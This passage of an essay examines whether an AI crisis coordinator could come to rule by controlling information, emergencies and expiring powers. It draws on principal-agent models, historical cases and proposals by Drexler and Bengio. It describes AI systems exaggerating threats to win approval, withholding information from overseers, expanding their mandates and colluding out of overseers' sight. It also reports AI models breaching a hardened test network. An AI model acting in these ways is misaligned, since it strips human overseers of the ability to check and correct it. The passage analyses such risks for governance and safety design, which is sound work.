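Trust affects how much the overseers check, however. In Aghion and Tirole's model, they investigate until the cost of a little more checking equals (1 − αe)B, where α is the chance of agreement and B is the value of the overseers' best response. Suppose B is 1 and reaching a probability E of being informed costs E²/2. The overseers then choose E = 1 − αe. If the coordinator is informed 90% of the time, the results are:

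| What the overseers believe α to be | True α | Chance that the overseers are informed | Coordinator's view prevails | They approve something they would have rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 15% | 77% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 15% | 77% | 38% |

A coordinator that deserves its overseers' trust can have a lot of real authority and do little damage. An unreliable coordinator does almost twice as much damage if the overseers believe it is reliable, because they stop checking.

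Urgency also discourages checking. Suppose the best response does one unit of good per hour, an unchecked response does 0.9 units on average, and an hour of checking has a 50% chance of identifying the best response. Waiting an hour to check loses 0.9 units, but adds an expected 0.05 units for each hour that remains. If the response will be useful for 19 hours, the loss and the expected gain are equal. If it will be useful for less time than that, the overseers do better to approve the coordinator's proposal at once. They could spend days checking a plan to treat a fungus, but it would be rational to approve a plan against a fast intruder without checking it.

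Overseers responsible for too many decisions lose control in the same way. Adding overseers does not necessarily help, because each may leave the investigating to the others. Aghion and Tirole also note that a subordinate with several superiors can sometimes play them off against one another.

They give one exception to the rule that ignorant superiors have no real control. The overseers could refuse to approve anything until the coordinator produced evidence that ruled out the most harmful responses. This works only if the overseers can verify the evidence and the coordinator knows what they would consider harmful. *Superintelligence 15* makes a related point about AIs that describe their plans before acting. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the AI has to choose what to mention. If the coordinator wrongly assumed that nobody minded losing the northern wheat fields, it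 would have no reason to mention them.

A subordinate may also withhold information so that its superior cannot check its proposals. In the model, a subordinate that is informed 90% of the time helps its superior investigate only if it values the superior's favourite option more than 90% as much as its own favourite. A coordinator with no stake in which response wins would have no motive to withhold information, but its designers might create one by rewarding it whenever the overseers approved a proposal.

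The comparison with employees is in some ways too pessimistic. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into investigating when they expect their superiors to overrule them, so a company can benefit from leaving superiors too busy to interfere. If a coordinator investigates just as hard however often people overrule it, its overseers can check it more without reducing its effort.

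### Wide sight without command

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, several United States agencies held information about the attackers but did not put it together. In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The director has access to intelligence from across the government, advises the president and draws up the overall intelligence budget.

The director received much less power to give orders. Most of the agencies stayed inside other departments, mainly the Department of Defense, and Congress instructed the director to respect the authority of the department heads. Under the 2004 law, the director needed the consent of an agency's head to move $150 million or more, or 5% or more of the agency's intelligence funds, out of that agency in a year.

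In 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that normally belonged to the local CIA chief. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, told its staff to carry on as before. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair left office the next year.

So an official can have broad access to information without ruling, which counts against the sovereignty premise. But the director was never the only source of information. Each agency still collected its own, and the president could ask the CIA, the Pentagon or anyone else for a second opinion. In the model's terms, the superiors were often informed. A coordinator that alone received the reports of four guardians would be in a much stronger position, even if it had no more right to give orders than Blair had.

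One could also object to using human agencies as evidence at all, because their staff have general capability and use it to resist. No one had to explain to CIA officers what Blair's claim would mean for them. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials and the director of the FBI prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme, and President George W. Bush agreed to change it. The public learned of the programme the following year because officials had talked to reporters.

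The narrowness that makes a guardian safer on its own could also make it more useful to a tyrant. Suppose a coordinator ordered the disease guardian to withhold vaccine from a rebellious province, on the pretext that the supply was contaminated. A guardian that understood only virology could test the vaccine but would not recognize the order as a punishment, so it would not look for a way around the order, threaten to resign or warn a journalist.

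This seems to me a serious weakness in the comparison, though a guardian does not have to understand an order to refuse it.

Designers could build a guardian that cannot exclude a province, whoever gives the order, just as a time-locked safe stays shut even for the bank manager. Guardians based on foundation models might recognise the exclusion as punishment, although copies of the same model might all believe the same false story. If human drivers still deliver the vaccine by lorry, they can resist too.

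### Five conditions for rule

These cases suggest five conditions that turn coordination into rule: the coordinator is the only source of information about threats, guardians or officials carry out its orders automatically, it decides when an emergency exists, nobody can reverse its decisions before they do permanent harm, and its powers have no end date.

| Office | Only source of information | Commands enforcement | Declares the emergency | No timely reversal | No end date |
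|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal des conflits | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Director of National Intelligence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Roman dictator | No | Yes | No | Largely | No |
| German president in 1930 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes |

No single condition is enough to make a coordinator a sovereign. The Tribunal is permanent and nobody can appeal its decisions, but it doesn't govern France. A Roman dictator commanded armies but still had to step down. The German presidency met four of the conditions and came closest to sovereignty.

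An AI coordinator could differ most from these officials by being the only source of information, which none of them was. If only the coordinator could interpret the sensor data, and its proposals had to take effect within minutes, it could rule without commanding anyone, because ministers would have no basis for refusing to sign the orders it proposed. A coordinator that commanded the guardians and declared emergencies could rule even over well-informed ministers if they could not reverse its orders in time.

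In the crop failure, a coordinator might meet the conditions for handling the diseased wheat but not for handling an intruder in the irrigation network. Plant pathologists could examine the wheat themselves and would have weeks to object to a treatment. Hardly anyone could check a claim about an intruder before the coordinator shut the network down. An hour-long shutdown would be one decision the coordinator made on its own, but if the shutdown lasted until the coordinator declared the danger over, the coordinator would control the water.

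An end date does little if the holder of the power can extend it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. In a 2005 foreword to Schmitt's book, Strong warned that American law already contained enough open-ended emergency powers to let the executive act as it chose. A coordinator's powers could become permanent in a similar way if the people voting on each renewal relied on the coordinator to tell them whether the danger had passed.

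### One case at a time

A coordinator could also meet these conditions gradually. Suppose a wheat fungus gives farm workers a lung disease, and the coordinator reasonably assigns it to the disease guardian because people are ill. The next fungus infects no people, but losing the harvest would cause malnutrition, so the coordinator follows the earlier case. It then assigns the same guardian a plague of locusts and, later, a shortage of fertiliser. Each decision resembles the one before it, but together they eventually put a guardian against human disease in charge of the farms.

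The overseers might notice each small extension of the coordinator's role and still allow it. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts first and the superior can stop the work later, but loses something by doing so. The superior steps in only when the subordinate's choice would cause a greater loss. Suppose the overseers would lose 10 units by reversing an assignment and 3 from each extension. They would be right to leave each extension alone, but after ten they would have lost 30 units.

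Retraining could speed this up. If designers used the coordinator's past assignments as examples of correct ones, it would learn to interpret its mandate in line with the locust decision, even though nobody had changed the words "human disease" in the mandate itself.

It would be hard to tell from the records how far this had gone. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate, but point out that subordinates learn not to propose what their superiors would reject. If the overseers had approved the last 500 assignments, the coordinator might have learned exactly what they wanted, or they might have stopped checking the assignments.

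Precedents are also slow to undo. After the 1942 ruling on Roscoe Filburn's wheat, the Supreme Court went 53 years without striking down a federal law for reaching private conduct too remote from commerce, though it had the authority to do so throughout. In 1995, it rejected a ban on guns near schools on that ground.

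## Keeping broad understanding apart from the power to command

Designers could accept a generally capable coordinator and still try to keep it from ruling. They could limit it to giving advice, or give it emergency powers that soon expire. They could also run several coordinators that check one another, or leave most of the defence to the people who own the pumps, networks and fields.

### Advice with nothing to gain from acceptance

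Drexler expects many tasks to resemble translation, where a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow job, though he leaves open how many. He also warns that an autonomous corporation with the same broad understanding could do enormous harm if its only aim were profit.

Advising on a crisis is riskier than translating, because the advice changes the world when people follow it. Drexler's answer to this risk depends on what developers reward. Suppose spraying the wheat would prevent 60 units of harm and burning the infected fields would prevent 50. Ministers have a 50% chance of agreeing to spray, and a 90% chance of agreeing to burn if the coordinator exaggerates how fast the fungus spreads. A coordinator rewarded for the harm it actually prevents would earn more on average by exaggerating and recommending burning, because 0.9 × 50 = 45 is more than 0.5 × 60 = 30.

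Drexler would instead reward the coordinator for how much harm its advice would prevent *if people accepted it*. Spraying then scores 60 and burning 50, no matter how likely the ministers are to agree, so the coordinator gains nothing by frightening them.

This removes one motive for manipulation, but the reward is hard to calculate. After a real crisis, developers can see only what followed from the advice people took. They would have to score the rejected advice by simulation, and training might teach the coordinator to exploit the simulator's errors. Drexler also acknowledges that if developers compete for clients, the most appealing advice may sell better than the most useful, just as false news stories can attract the most attention.

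He would also have the coordinator offer several options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each. In the crop failure, it would estimate how likely a fungus or an intruder was to be the cause and predict the effects of each response. Ministers would decide which guardian to call, whether to disconnect the irrigation network and who should treat the wheat.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

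Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system with broad understanding and no goals. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this system, called Scientist AI. LawZero's design principle is that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, software turns most of the text into records of who claimed what. It can be true that a minister said the wheat is safe even if the wheat is dying, so the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the wheat is safe. It is meant to learn from human writing by explaining what people say, without imitating their goals.

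Training rewards the Predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward it for the effects of its answers, or even choose between versions based on how well they performed after release. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but training never favours one effect over another.

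Separate code, which people can inspect, takes any actions. Before it releases a plan, it gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely the plan is to cause a specified harm and how likely that harm is if the system does nothing. Suppose the chance of famine is 20% without the plan and 50% with it. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. If the designers allowed the odds to rise no more than threefold, the system would withhold the plan. A plan that made famine less likely would pass this test.

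The main safety result is that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some candidates over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that fit together, or a few very large ones. They argue that C is small because nothing in training directly rewards such a pattern. These are assumptions about systems that nobody has built at scale, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test them.

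The result doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the data would contain enough information to recognise a given hazard, which is the main difficulty with orphan threats. If nothing in the data pointed to a new wheat fungus, even an honest Predictor would give famine a low probability. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes such a system as one that may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and a coordinator that withheld a warning would still have missed the threat.

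LawZero now has the money to try this, after Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for it in September 2026. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for researchers and computing power. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). They will first be used to block risky actions by other AI systems. This is easier than triage, because a system can block a harmful plan without finding a good one.

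### Deciding on advice nobody can check

Ministers who cannot check a recommendation may have only formal authority. But they can make a real decision without checking every fact. One test of a real decision is whether different ministers, given the same forecasts, would choose differently.

Suppose the coordinator predicts that one plan will save more wheat but leave two cities without electricity for a week, while another will keep the power on but lose an extra tenth of the harvest. Ministers may be unable to verify either prediction, but the choice still depends on how much they care about each loss. If the coordinator instead offers only one plan, predicting that it has a 95% chance of preventing famine and that everything else will fail, almost any minister would sign, so the coordinator would have made the decision.

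The system could also make much of the decision by choosing which options to list. Ten optional measures can be combined into 1,024 plans, too many for anyone to compare in an emergency. Drexler suggests judging an option inferior if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Removing the inferior options helps, but hundreds might remain. Ministers could require the list to include the mildest plan and doing nothing, or have a second system draw up its own list.

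A record of past forecasts would help too. If the coordinator had assigned a 70% probability to each of 200 events and about 140 of them had happened, ministers would have good reason to trust it the next time, even if they didn't understand how it worked. Common threats can provide such a record, but there may be only a handful of past orphan threats, all unlike one another.

### How long people have

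People can act on advice only if they have time to consider it. Drexler expects AI to control fast tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles, but thinks people will have time to make strategic decisions. He points out that people can spend decades on a strategy that includes immediate responses, as the United States has done with its nuclear plans. Under pressure, a leader could also glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct.

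Drexler thinks that very few surprises will require a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed. He adds that people could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But an orphan threat may be one of those few surprises, and a coordinator with enough flexibility to handle it would in effect have residual authority. How often this matters depends on how fast harm grows.

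If harm doubles every T hours, waiting D hours multiplies it by 2^(D/T):

| Harm doubles every | Growth during one day of deliberation | Delay that makes the harm 10% worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.03 times | 2.9 days |
| 3 days | 1.26 times | 9.9 hours |
| 6 hours | 16 times | 50 minutes |
| 1 hour | About 17 million times | 8 minutes |

The harm from the crop failure would reach its limit before any part of it became 17 million times worse. Malware that started on one irrigation controller and doubled its infections every hour would reach all 10,000 controllers on a network in a little over 13 hours. A week's delay would therefore allow no more infections than a day's, though the intruder could use the extra time to do more damage.

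The second row roughly matches the speed of COVID-19 in several European countries in March 2020, when confirmed cases doubled about every three days. Suppose officials take five days to notice such an outbreak, one day to decide on a response and three to carry it out. Cases grow eightfold in those nine days. If a coordinator made the decision instantly, they would grow 6.3-fold. If it had no power to decide but detected the outbreak in one day instead of five, they would grow only 3.2-fold. For a threat like this, the coordinator's understanding would therefore limit the growth in cases more than its authority would.

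An attacker could leave far less time to prepare before hospitals filled up by releasing a virus in many cities at once. An outbreak that started in 50 cities would reach a given size about 17 days sooner than one that started in a single city, even with the same doubling time.

Cyberattacks leave less time. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test of AI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title broke through in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five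 hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, on a network that AISI had spent five months building.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the router settings gave the models better access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

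Fifteen hours is the time for one attack on one network, so it can't go straight into the table as a doubling time. Someone could run a thousand attacks at once for $168,000, at the median cost per run, and those that succeeded might all do so within a day or two. If defenders noticed an intruder in the first hour, an official would probably have time to approve disconnecting one network, but a council would have much more trouble deciding what to do about a thousand networks.

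Some parts of an attack are already much faster. Digital Today reports that in AISI's April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, which could take an expert about 12 hours. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the December result during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his advice, which includes dealing with security flaws within hours instead of days.

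A scare in October 2026 turned out better. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. But word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

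In that case, people acted quickly enough without a central coordinator. But everyone knew what kind of threat it was, the developers had a fix, and website owners already had the right to restrict their own sites. An orphan threat might have none of these advantages.

In the crop failure, leaving every decision to ministers would do fairly little harm if the cause was a fungus. If the infected area doubled every three days, a day of discussion would let it grow by about a quarter. But if the cause was an intruder spreading every hour, the ministers could lose the whole irrigation network in that day. An advisory coordinator would therefore need a guardian that could stop the intruder under its own mandate, or someone with the power to act before the ministers finished talking.

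### Powers that expire

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to grant such power in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks. After a major terrorist attack, the executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. Another two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

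In a legislature of 100 members, 21 opponents could therefore end the emergency after six months. The president alone can renew an American national emergency, but under Ackerman's plan emergency powers lapse unless more and more legislators agree to keep them. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, but any later extension needs 60%.

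Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to the government's information. This oversight matters even more with an AI coordinator, since legislators who hear only its account of the danger may renew its powers with an 80% vote every time.

A coordinator's powers would have to expire much sooner. It might disconnect a network for one hour on its own authority. An official on duty could extend this to a day, and a council majority could extend it to a week. Extensions beyond a week would require a larger share of the council's votes.

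The designers could also limit its actions in that hour to holding and isolating. It could cut the irrigation controllers off from outside networks or stop shipments of seed from an infected region, but it could not spray or burn fields, widen a guardian's mandate or commission a new guardian. In the crop failure, the coordinator would decide only whether to take such steps before consulting people, who would still decide what the threat was, who should treat the wheat and when to reconnect the controllers.

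This seems the best of these designs for a fast threat that no guardian covers, because it adds almost no delay at the start. It does depend on a safe action being available. Haigh advises organisations to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. An irrigation company that had prepared this way could lose its outside connection for an hour without losing any water, but without that preparation every pump might stop.

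Even a safe measure can become harmful if it lasts too long. Wheat that could survive three days without water would die if the council took a week to vote. So the time limit should depend on how long the crops can go without water, and the designers would have to work that out for each system before a crisis.

A coordinator could also get around a time limit by using its power repeatedly. If it could disconnect the network for an hour whenever it saw a new danger, it could do so 24 times a day. The designers could cap the total at, say, ten hours a month, but then an attacker could set off ten false alarms and strike when the coordinator had no hours left.

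Some dangers would also outlast the emergency powers. If a pandemic went on for two years, Ackerman's rule would let a fifth of the legislature end those powers while people were still dying. That may be acceptable, because after six months legislators would have had time to pass ordinary laws for a danger everyone now understood. It would be much less acceptable if those laws depended on forecasts that only the coordinator could make.

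### Coordinators that check one another

With several broad coordinators, ministers would have a second source of forecasts. A common objection is that advanced AIs would secretly cooperate against the people they advise. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and that designers can readily prevent it.

He argues that AI systems can collude more easily if they are few, similar, and interact repeatedly in full view of the group. Collusion is harder if there are many different systems with conflicting roles, each making one decision without knowing what the others are doing. He would therefore have some systems propose answers and others criticise them. Each system would start every problem with no memory of the last and receive only the information it needed. If a deception worked only when every system took part, one honest critic could expose it.

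Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) argues that the whole arrangement can be trustworthy even when no single part is. He says large human projects work this way, since reviewers and auditors catch problems without anyone having to control what every employee thinks.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. This evidence suggests that keeping systems apart is harder in practice than it sounds, but it doesn't refute Drexler, who claims only that designers can prevent collusion if they set up the right conditions.

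Drexler's conditions also suit a system that answers single questions more than one that manages a crisis. A coordinator that kept no memory between answers would have no record that it had disconnected the irrigation network an hour earlier. Someone could keep a log for it, but rival coordinators that all read the log could respond to one another's decisions, which Drexler says makes collusion easier.

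Honest rivals can mislead people too, if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose three coordinators each have a 90% chance of correctly telling a fungus from an intruder. Their errors might be independent, or a fault in their shared training data might make all three wrong in 5% of cases, with independent errors in the rest:

| Errors | All three are right | All three are wrong | They disagree |
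|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Shared fault in 5% of cases | 80.8% | 5.0% | 14.2% |

A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times if the errors are independent, and about once in 17 with the shared fault. Yet the faulty set would look better to its users, because its answers would agree more often and leave fewer disputes to settle.

Designers who want independent errors must therefore accept more disagreement. In this example, people would have to settle about a quarter of all cases themselves. They would at least know which cases needed attention, and the coordinators could suggest a test to tell the two explanations apart, such as examining a leaf. In the crop failure, people would decide which coordinator to believe and what to do next. A holding action would be in place while they investigated, because otherwise every disagreement would give an intruder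 more time.

Using three Scientist AIs might not solve this. Bengio and colleagues' safety result applies to a single Predictor, and they leave to future work whether it holds when several interact. Predictors trained on the same data would probably also lack knowledge of the same fungus.

### Defence in many hands

The last design avoids a central coordinator as far as possible. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a network of automatic watchers that also watch one another. They focus mainly on attacks using advanced nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision), but they think a world that could withstand those attacks would also be safe from biological ones.

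The watchers would show people what they saw only if it met criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand. Peterson and colleagues compare this to ThinThread, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme that encrypted data about individuals. Officials could read the data only if a judge found probable cause to connect someone with a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the September 11 attacks.

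The network's design would be public so that anyone could inspect it, and all the countries involved would switch the network on at the same time. Nobody would be in charge of the whole network. Its watchers would detect and respond to attacks, and would take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned.

But Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the network would have "an effective monopoly of force". The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of *legitimate* force, so the network would have much of what makes a government sovereign, even if no single watcher did. People could control it only through the rules they had agreed on and any procedure they had for changing them.

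That is an improvement on a coordinator that can interpret its own powers, but it handles orphan threats poorly. If nobody had written a rule about wheat, the watchers would record the spread of the fungus without alerting anyone. Changing the rule might require the consent of every country that had switched the network on. Making the rules harder to change would make the network safer from a takeover, but an unforeseen threat could then spread for longer.

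The network would also need computers that attackers couldn't break into. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each program only the permissions it needs. But companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on less secure foundations, and few want to start again. Even after a major breach, organisations tend to spend more on the methods they already use.

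*Framework for a Hypercapable World* suggests this might change. Drexler expects AI to write software together with mathematical proofs that the software does what it should, which would make replacing old systems much cheaper. He also thinks AI could let countries build defences so quickly and on such a scale that attacking would be pointless. Countries would let one another verify that these systems were purely defensive without revealing other secrets. People would choose among plans from competing AI systems, and specialised systems would carry out the parts of the chosen plan.

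The defences would have to be in place before the attack, and Haigh's estimate suggests that anyone may be able to download a very capable attacker within about a year. Drexler wants analysts to prepare plans now for leaders to adopt once they see the need. This is sensible, but it could leave the world poorly defended until something frightens its leaders into acting.

In the crop failure, decentralised defence would leave nearly every decision to the companies, farmers and governments that own the controllers, fields and grain. If the controllers ran software that had been proved secure, officials could largely rule out an intruder and start looking for a disease. Nobody would have to wait for a central decision, but the whole response would depend on the slowest participants.

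How much that matters depends on whether partial success is enough. Suppose 1,000 irrigation companies each have a 99% chance of securing their controllers in time. On average ten would fail, and there would be almost no chance of all 1,000 succeeding. Losing ten companies' harvests would be bad but survivable. If 1,000 farmers had the same chance of containing a fungus, the ten who failed could reinfect everyone else.
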